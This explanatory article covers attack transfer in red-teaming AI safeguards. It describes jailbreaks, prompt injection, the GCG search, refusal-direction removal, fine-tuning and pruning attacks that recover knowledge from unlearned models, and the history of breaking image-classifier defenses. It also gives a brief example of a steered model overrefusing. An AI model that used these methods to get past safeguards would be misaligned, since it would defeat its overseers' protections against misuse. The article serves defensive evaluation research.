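# Transferring attacks across defenses to stress-test AI safeguards

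## What it means to transfer an attack from one safeguard to another

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn dangerous information from the text they train on. Developers therefore add safeguards, or defenses, to stop a model from giving harmful help or obeying an attacker. In red teaming, evaluators attack these safeguards before anyone hostile does. Attack transfer is a form of red teaming in which the evaluator takes an attack built against one safeguard and tries it on another.

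Most of these attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it is meant to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against the user's wishes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticize the common practice of testing a new safeguard on a fixed collection of prompts that worked against earlier models. A safeguard can pass such a test and still fail against a reworked version of the same attack.

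### Where the safeguards act

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The model combines a prompt with these weights layer by layer, and the intermediate results are its internal activity. The last layer produces the reply one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. A safeguard can be built into the weights, act on the internal activity, or operate outside the model.

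Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. These refusals tend to depend on how a request looks. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows OpenAI's o3 model answering a technical question about firing pyrotechnics but refusing the same question in slightly more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training to score the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

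Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that there is nothing left to refuse. The developer trains a finished model on two bodies of text, one to forget and one to retain. This method also works by changing the model's weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result as a model indistinguishable from one trained without the dangerous material.

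Circuit breakers act on a model's internal activity. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train a model so that activity that would lead to harmful output shifts in an unrelated direction, and the reply breaks down partway. They argue that this should work whatever the prompt, because every attack must eventually produce that activity.

Resistance to malicious fine-tuning concerns models whose weights are published, because anyone who downloads the weights can undo the safeguards with further training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such protections into two strategies. "Anchoring" aims to make harmful training ineffective, while "self-destruction" lets the training proceed but ruins the model's general ability. The developer has to build either kind into the weights before release, because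 it has no control over them afterwards.

Safeguard classifiers are separate models that screen what goes into the guarded model and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which one classifier reads the prompt and another follows the reply token by token and can halt it midway. This separation has since become less clear, because *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds small detectors that read the guarded model's internal activity.

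The first four safeguards are all trained into the model, so they all change its weights. Circuit breakers differ from refusal training because they target the internal activity behind a harmful answer rather than the answer itself.

### Direct and adapted transfer

Suppose a bakery trains its chatbot to refuse requests for the ginger cake recipe but lets it discuss anything else. An evaluator finds that the chatbot refuses to give her "the recipe" but will discuss the spices, then the quantities, then the oven. She gets the whole recipe by splitting the forbidden request into smaller ones that look harmless.

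She now tries the same questions on a rival bakery's chatbot, which also relies on refusal training. This is transfer between models. If the questions work again, she has learned that two models with the same kind of safeguard share a weakness, but nothing about other kinds of safeguard.

Meanwhile, the first bakery adds a classifier that checks each conversation as it grows and ends it once the pieces add up to a recipe. The evaluator first tries direct transfer, sending her old questions unchanged, and the classifier cuts her off. But it checks only one conversation at a time, so she asks each question in a fresh conversation and combines the answers herself. This is adapted transfer, in which she keeps the method but changes it to fit a safeguard it was not designed for. Its success shows that blocking the original questions was not enough, and suggests that the two safeguards share a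 weakness, since each checks only part of the information she collects.

An evaluator transferring an attack may reuse a finished piece of text, the procedure that produces such text, or only the idea behind the procedure. Reusing the text is direct transfer, and so is rerunning the procedure on the new target with its original objective. Keeping the idea but rewriting the objective is adapted transfer. The difference can decide the result. Earlier work had reported one attack as ineffective against unlearning, but after Łucki and colleagues made small changes to its objective, it recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

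### Access, and the prompt search called GCG

That attack was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds text after it, usually gibberish. It searches for the text that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun this way tends to go on to give the requested content. The search uses gradients, which estimate how changing each token of the added text would affect the likelihood of that agreeing start. GCG uses these estimates to shortlist replacements, tries some of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

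Computing gradients requires white-box access, where the attacker can see the model's weights and internal activity. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access by whether the attacker also sees the model's scores for possible outputs or only the finished text. The scores make a search much easier because they show whether a failed attempt came close, while an attacker who sees only the finished text has to work from refusals.

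An attacker can get around this limit through transfer between models, by running the search on an open model and then sending the resulting text to a closed one. Zou and colleagues optimized their text on small open models, over many requests at once, and reported success rates of up to 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 percent on Google's PaLM-2, though only 2.1 percent on Claude. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent, although many readers had taken the earlier results to mean that such texts work on models in general. On several models with more thorough safety training, the transferred text did not raise the success rate, and text optimized on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version.

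Similarity between models seems to be part of the explanation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. They also measured the models' internal similarity by checking whether two models placed the same harmless prompts close together. A prompt's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on a very similar model, but only sometimes on a dissimilar one. When they trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers, jailbreaks built on the imitator worked better on the original. This fits a guess by Zou and colleagues that the GPT models in their own study may have been so vulnerable because one of the source models, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

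None of this shows what happens when the safeguard changes. Two copies of one model may be nearly identical in most respects, but if one has refusal training and the other has circuit breakers, breaking them may take different attacks.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the target. The usual example is a list of known jailbreak prompts. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for a particular safeguard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains that the difference matters because people tuned every existing attack, including its settings, against earlier defenses. There is therefore a good chance that an existing attack will work badly on a new defense for reasons unrelated to that defense's strength.

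GCG with its standard goal falls between static and adaptive attacks. It generates new text for each target, so it is not static in the way a list is. But its goal is to get a first line that agrees to the request, which made sense against refusal training and may be the wrong goal against a safeguard that lets the first line through and interrupts later. Nasr and colleagues do not count such off-the-shelf searches as adaptive, and that seems right. Adapted transfer produces an adaptive attack by definition, and the evaluator does not have to invent one from nothing.

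### Attack success rate, HarmBench and universal jailbreaks

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack gets the forbidden result. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is a harmful behavior, $g$ the attack method, $f$ the target model and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ the prompts that the attack produces. The model's reply to each prompt, up to $T$ tokens long, is $f_T(x_i)$. The judge $c$, usually another model, returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 otherwise.

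The formula is simple, but its result is sensitive to how the attack is tested and scored. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing $T$ alone could shift the success rate by up to 30 percent under the simple text-matching judges of earlier papers. Meade and colleagues subtract the rate at which a model gives harmful answers with no attack, so that the attack isn't credited with answers the model would have given anyway. Angell and colleagues sample ten replies to each prompt and record both the average score and the worst case. Success rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable, which makes it harder to tell whether an attack transferred.

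HarmBench is a public test set meant to keep test conditions the same across evaluations. It has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, with a standard judge and a standard reply length. A hundred of the text behaviors are "contextual", meaning they come with specific background material so that a search engine cannot easily supply the answer. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) singles these out as important because realistic context raises the success rate of jailbreaks. HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly attempted the harmful behavior, even if it did so badly. This separates the strength of the safeguard from the skill of the model, but a high score does not necessarily mean that the replies would be useful to a criminal.

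For the gravest misuse, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, evaluators often set a harder target, the universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define this as an attack that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. They reason that a novice attempting a complicated process needs help at many steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so an occasional successful reply is of little use. "Universal" here means that the attack works across requests. Some papers, including Meade and colleagues', also use the word for attacks that work across models, which is a separate property.

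### What a failed attack proves

If one attack gets past a safeguard under the conditions its developer said it would withstand, the safeguard can be broken, no matter how many other attacks fail. But if the developer promised protection only for a model that stays on the company's own servers, an attack that requires access to the model's weights does not refute that claim.

An attack may fail because the safeguard is strong, or because the attack was weak or badly applied. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because the evaluator made a correctable error in applying them. They recommend basic checks, such as running the attack on a similar model without the defense, where it ought to succeed, and doubling the number of search steps. If the success rate rises with the extra steps, the evaluator had stopped too early. Even after these checks, testing can only, in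 the words of Nasr and colleagues, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

In the first large HarmBench comparison, Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. Every attack did poorly against at least one model, and vice versa, so the failure of one attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. They also trained a model specifically to resist GCG. When Zou and colleagues later tested that model alongside their circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on 7.8 percent of requests. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts, succeeded on 59.9 percent, not far below the 69.5 percent it reached on an ordinary refusal-trained model from the same family. An evaluator who had tried only GCG would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

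Adapting an attack requires knowledge of the safeguard, which evaluators assume the attacker has. This assumption goes back to the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. A key is easier to replace than a whole design. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, allowing the defender a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

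Companies do not always publish the full details of their safeguards. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their classifiers out of their paper for security, and this secrecy probably does slow some attackers down. But it is a poor basis for an evaluation, because a safeguard that works only while its design is secret may fail once the design leaks. When a model's weights are published, hardly anything about its protection can stay secret. The developer commits to a protection at release, and attackers can study it for as long as they like before choosing how to attack.

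## The precedent: defenses for image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Evaluators learned these rules through mistakes with image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "truck" or "airplane". Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published dozens of defenses for these classifiers, and a few attackers broke most of the ones they examined, largely by reworking existing attacks. Image classifiers are a clearer test case than chatbots because a label is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

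### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images whose alterations were too small for people to see. In an early case of transfer between models, the same altered images tended to fool networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different pictures.

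To find such an image, an attacker turns the classifier's training upside down. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how badly a classifier with weights $\theta$ does on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Training changes the weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to make the loss large:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

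Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed changes. A common rule lets each color value change by at most $\varepsilon$, often 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The standard way to attack this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write one step of it as

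$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for every color value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD moves each value a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has passed the limit back within it, and the process repeats. GCG, the text attack from the previous section, also follows gradients, but it has to swap whole tokens, while PGD can change a pixel slightly.

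Papers in this field usually report the accuracy that remains under attack, so a low number means a successful attack.

### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded them all. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

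Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than claimed, even against a strong existing attack that was not designed to evade them. One had caught 99 percent of the images from simple attacks, but caught 81 percent from the stronger attack while wrongly flagging 28 percent of ordinary images.

To beat the detectors outright, Carlini and Wagner kept their search method and changed its objective. For one detector, they merged the classifier and detector into a single function, with "adversarial" as one more class to avoid. The search then succeeded every time. Using the same function, they also defeated a detector that reads the classifier's internal layers.

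Carlini and Wagner also adapted their merged function to a defense that switched off random parts of the network (a technique called dropout) and flagged any image whose label kept changing. The detector still caught 60 percent of the attacks, because its output varied over such a wide range that the search couldn't balance it against the other terms. They then abandoned the merged function and searched for a single image that fooled several sampled, fixed versions of the randomized network, which worked 98 percent of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly good defense. Dropout was still the only one of the ten defenses that Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken", because it forced them to make larger changes to the images.

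### Hidden gradients, 2018

The next study, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defenses that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks and had just been accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven shared the same weakness, a reliance on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left an attacker with no useful gradient to follow. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. They could not refute the claims made for the other two, both of which used adversarial training, described below.

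One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, shows how the adaptation works. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like mercury rising past the marks on a thermometer. With ten marks, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In general, with $l$ marks, digit number $k$ is

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Raising the brightness from 0.66 to 0.67 changes none of the digits. The gradient through this step is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to choose a direction. The defense's designers built a special attack for the encoded inputs, but the classifier kept 50 percent accuracy against it.

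Athalye and colleagues went back to ordinary gradient steps and gave them a substitute for the blocked one:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

The smooth version climbs steadily once the brightness passes the mark, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 like the real digit. In each round of the attack, the attacker first runs the image through the real defense, jumps included, and computes the loss. The attacker then traces the loss back to the pixels to get a gradient, using the smooth version only for this step. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it points in roughly the right direction, which is enough over many rounds. Accuracy fell to 1 percent with changes about half the size the designers had allowed, and to zero at the full size. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth version for both steps, the attack worked far less well, presumably because it was then optimizing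 against the smooth classifier instead of the real one.

Athalye and colleagues named the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and applied it to other defenses, using a different stand-in for each. Some defenses clean up an image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression. The cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, so on the backward pass the attacker can treat the cleaning step as if it did nothing. If the cleaning is random, the attacker also averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. With these two techniques, they reduced the accuracy of the strongest defense in one group of clean-up defenses from over 60 percent to zero.

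These defenses had looked robust because a robustness test records only whether a search found an adversarial example. The search fails if no adversarial example exists or if the gradient is zero, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Thermometer encoding had removed the gradients that guide the search without removing the adversarial examples.

An evaluator can often tell the two cases apart by comparing attacks whose order of strength is known. An attacker who sees the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. It should have been a warning, then, that a version of thermometer encoding with extra training kept 80 percent accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67 percent against images transferred from another model. It is equally suspicious if a single gradient step beats many steps, or if random guessing finds examples that PGD missed. An attack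 with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed, since it could turn the whole picture gray.

### Thirteen defenses, 2020

In 2017 almost no designers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks. By 2020 nearly all did, a habit that Nasr and colleagues say the field mostly lost when it moved on to language models. Defenses tested this way could still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses that represented different ideas and got past all of them, though they did not reduce every one to zero accuracy.

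The attacks needed no new techniques, only changes suited to each defense, and sometimes those changes were small. One defense, which combined several networks trained to disagree with each other, had a reported accuracy of 48 percent under attack. Tripling the step size of PGD cut that to 26 percent, and running 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10 percent. Repeated runs and a second type of attack eliminated the remaining accuracy. Another defense, k-winners-take-all, deliberately made the loss so jagged that the gradient at any one point was meaningless. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 nearby points smoothed out the jaggedness.

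Other defenses required giving the attack a new goal. One detector rejected images if the classifier was suspiciously confident about them, or if a little random noise changed the label. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier is overconfident about, so the detector caught them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Once they had also made these images stable under noise, the detector caught none of them.

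ME-Net is the most useful case for attack transfer because its designers had already borrowed a suitable attack, BPDA, but adapted it to only half of their defense. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The designers' attack handled the reconstruction but did not average over the random deletions at each step, and it left the classifier with 35 percent accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 random deletions per step and reduced accuracy to 15 percent.

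Tramèr and colleagues ask researchers not to use their attacks as templates. They point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it, so surviving old attacks is only a sanity check. This is a good argument against direct transfer but a much weaker one against adapted transfer, since their own thirteen attacks consist almost entirely of older techniques.

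### AutoAttack, a fixed suite

Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that no automated tool can replace this kind of work. Croce and Hein (2020) were more optimistic. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they argue that evaluations went wrong because every attack needed tuning by hand, and they propose AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance.

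Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One uses the standard loss. The other uses a new loss, because the standard one has a blind spot: if a classifier multiplies all its class scores by a large constant, its decisions stay the same but the gradient can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero. In its basic form the new loss is

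$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{1st}}-s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the best score among the other classes, and $s_{\text{1st}}$ and $s_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Any constant appears both above and below the line and cancels out. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradient, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. The suite counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

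Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that had no random components. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. The mix of attacks mattered, since one model kept 89 percent accuracy against PGD with the standard loss but had zero against PGD with the new loss.

AutoAttack was presented as a minimum test, and it became the standard one. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, adopted it and also called for adaptive attacks, to keep designers from tailoring their defenses to AutoAttack. In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still credited AutoAttack with setting the de facto standard.

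Some criticisms concern realism and computation. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that the default changes to images are so large that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that the attacks weaken as image resolution rises. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) criticizes the huge number of steps the attacks require, and *Adversarial Frontiers* criticizes testing at only one size of change.

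The more serious problem is that AutoAttack can miss weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues note that it cannot run directly on detectors and that it only partly broke two defenses that they broke completely. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one of these, k-winners-take-all, to 18.5 percent, while their own attack reduced it to less than 1 percent. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches for the best combination of parts from known attacks to use against each defense. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. So a fixed suite overestimates the robustness of some defenses, but a program can do at least part of the adapting that Tramèr and colleagues reserved for people.

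### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the cost of generating the examples made this impractical at first. Mądry and colleagues put the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

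The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the start of this section. At every training step, PGD attacks the current network and the network is then trained on the images PGD found, so the attack changes as the network improves.

Training against a weaker attack does not have the same effect. When Mądry and colleagues used a single large gradient step in place of PGD, the network learned to resist only the narrow range of images that this step produces and remained defenseless against PGD. When they trained with PGD, the network correctly classified 45.8 percent of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, and 87.3 percent of unaltered ones. The accuracy under attack was not impressive, but it held up in later tests. AutoAttack measured 44 percent for a network trained this way, and nearly all of the most robust defenses in Croce and Hein's comparison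 were variants of the method.

Adversarial training held up partly because it does not hide the gradient, so the original tests gave a fair measure of its robustness. PGD also seems to find perturbations close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and kept reaching similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

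The training protects only against the attacks it covered. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained against changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. Athalye and colleagues add that training against one measure of size, such as the largest change to any pixel, gives limited protection against attacks that use another.

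Flaws in the attack used for adversarial training also weaken the resulting defense. The 80 percent accuracy under attack reported for thermometer encoding came from adversarial training with its designers' own attack, which was weaker than BPDA. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net ended up at 32 percent, while the same type of network keeps more than 40 percent with adversarial training alone.

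## Attacks on refusal training turned against unlearning

Unlearning is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, not just hide it as refusal training does, so that even a successful jailbreak would not reveal it. Łucki and colleagues tested this claim by adapting attacks on refusal training for use against unlearned models.

They judge unlearning a failure if even one method recovers a significant part of the knowledge. The method must either leave the model's weights unchanged or retrain them on data barely related to that knowledge, because anyone can put a fact back into a model by training on it. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which no strategy at all should recover the knowledge.

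### The WMDP test and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the usual test of hazardous knowledge and the main unlearning method that Łucki and colleagues attacked. The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge, such as the precursors or components of a weapon. The conference version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 concern biology. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The model's answer is whichever letter, A to D, it gives the highest probability, even if it would have refused the question in conversation.

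The unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), trains a model to fill its own internal activity with noise when it reads hazardous text. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

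Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the model's activity at one chosen layer on token $t$, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the original model's activity at the same point, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The vector $\mathbf u$ is a random direction fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets its size. The first term pulls the activity on text the model should forget toward this vector, which later layers cannot use. The second term keeps the activity on ordinary text close to the original, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

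Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent. On MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, it fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from the model's internal activity, to check whether the knowledge was still there. The probes did little better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that RMU does "not merely mask or hide the information superficially". Elsewhere in the same paper they are less sure, writing that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

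### Why ordinary GCG failed against RMU

Li and colleagues also ran GCG, which searches for added text that makes a model begin its reply by agreeing. They tested it on two questions with a larger model, Yi-34B. GCG broke the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. The researchers took this as a sign of resilience.

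They had followed good practice by first running the attack on a model without the defense. But this control showed only that GCG could overcome refusal, and an RMU model does not refuse. Łucki and colleagues chatted with one and found that certain keywords made its output incoherent. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then made spelling mistakes, then wrote nonsense. In one WMDP question, the noise began at the first fragment of the word "virulence" and affected nearly everything after it.

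When given the beginning of a correct answer, the model still could not continue it. GCG could therefore have produced the agreeable first line it optimizes for without extracting any information.

GCG also adds its text in the wrong place, after the question. This kind of language model processes tokens in order, so the added text cannot change how the model processed the question, and by then the noise is already present. Łucki and colleagues warn that the noise disrupts standard GCG by default, which can make this kind of unlearning look stronger than it is. Thermometer encoding had misled evaluators of image classifiers in much the same way, because it stopped the search for adversarial images without removing them.

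### NPO and a refusal-trained baseline

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU with a second unlearning method and with ordinary refusal training, all on Zephyr-7B. For the refusal training they used DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred reply to a hazardous question was a refusal and the rejected one was the correct answer. With $r$ for the probability that the new model gives a reply, divided by the probability that the original model gives it, DPO minimizes

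$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log r_{\text{preferred}}-\beta\log r_{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can drift from the original. The loss falls as refusals become more likely and correct answers less likely.

NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) keeps only the rejected half:

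$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term makes the correct answers to hazardous questions less likely without training the model to refuse instead. It is a gentler form of gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. In the second term, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a good reply $y$ to a harmless prompt $x$. Łucki and colleagues added this term because their models collapsed without it.

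Zephyr-7B scored 64.4 percent on the WMDP biology questions in their setup. It scored 29.9 percent after RMU, 29.5 after NPO and 27.9 after DPO. DPO, the refusal training, produced the lowest score of the three, although nobody claims that refusal training removes knowledge. A low WMDP score alone therefore cannot show that a model has forgotten anything.

### Five ways to recover the knowledge

**Adapted GCG.** Łucki and colleagues put the optimized text before the question so that it could stop the model from recognizing the topic as hazardous. They also searched for text that made the unlearned model's internal activity resemble the original model's, rather than text that produced an agreeable first line. They took this idea from an existing attack on refusal-trained models that builds on GCG. For RMU, they gave extra weight to early tokens, before the noise could spread. The text they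 optimized on six questions raised accuracy across the whole test.

**Removing a direction.** This attack comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open chat models and averaged the internal activity for each group. The difference between the two averages is a vector, the refusal direction. If $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is that vector scaled to length 1, the attack replaces every internal activity $\mathbf x$ with

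$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf r}\,\hat{\mathbf r}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf x$$

which deletes the part of $\mathbf x$ that points along the refusal direction and leaves the rest alone. The models then largely stopped refusing. When Arditi and colleagues added the vector instead, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous. Later research complicates the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing an unsafe request and declining a task beyond the model's abilities.

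An RMU model produces noise instead of refusals, so Łucki and colleagues contrasted the unlearned model with the original. They ran the same hazardous questions through both, took the difference in activations at every layer, and removed each layer's own direction. The change of contrast seems to matter, since *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined six unlearned models and could extract a clean refusal direction from only one.

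**Fine-tuning.** Earlier researchers had found that further training on harmless data can undo refusal training. Łucki and colleagues tried this on unlearned models, using very small training sets, some of them taken from material the unlearning was meant to preserve. Training on ten examples of this material raised the RMU model's score from 29.9 to 61.6 percent.

**Pruning.** Other researchers had located the weights that matter for a model's refusals but not for its general ability, and disabled refusal by deleting them. Łucki and colleagues applied the same procedure to hazardous biology instead of refusals. Deleting 0.9 percent of the weights recovered much of the knowledge from the RMU model.

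The logit lens was developed to study how models work, not to attack refusal training. It converts the activity at an intermediate layer into a guess at the next token, so it can reveal an answer that a model works out in its middle layers and suppresses later. Łucki and colleagues used it to read the model's preference among the answer choices A, B, C and D at each layer.

### How much came back

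The table gives percent accuracy on the biology questions and, in parentheses, the share of the lost accuracy that each attack recovered. For example, adapted GCG raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9 to 53.9 percent, recovering 24.0 of the 34.5 points that RMU had removed, or about 70 percent.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
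| Adapted GCG | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Removing directions | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on five hazardous examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Reading intermediate layers | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |

Removing directions restored the RMU model completely. The extra 1 percent is too small to be meaningful on a test of this length. Four of the five attacks recovered more from RMU than from plain refusal training. The exception was the logit lens, which recovered almost nothing from the RMU model. This agrees with the probing results of Li and colleagues, so their probes had worked correctly. The probes measured the model's activations while the noise was present, although the knowledge was still in the weights.

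In an earlier attack, described in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) removed a single direction from every layer and recovered much of the knowledge but not all of it. They concluded that RMU also had a deeper mechanism that kept the rest inaccessible. Łucki and colleagues measured 54.2 percent with a single direction and 64.7 percent with separate directions for each layer, so most or all of what looked like a deeper mechanism was probably a limit of the attack.

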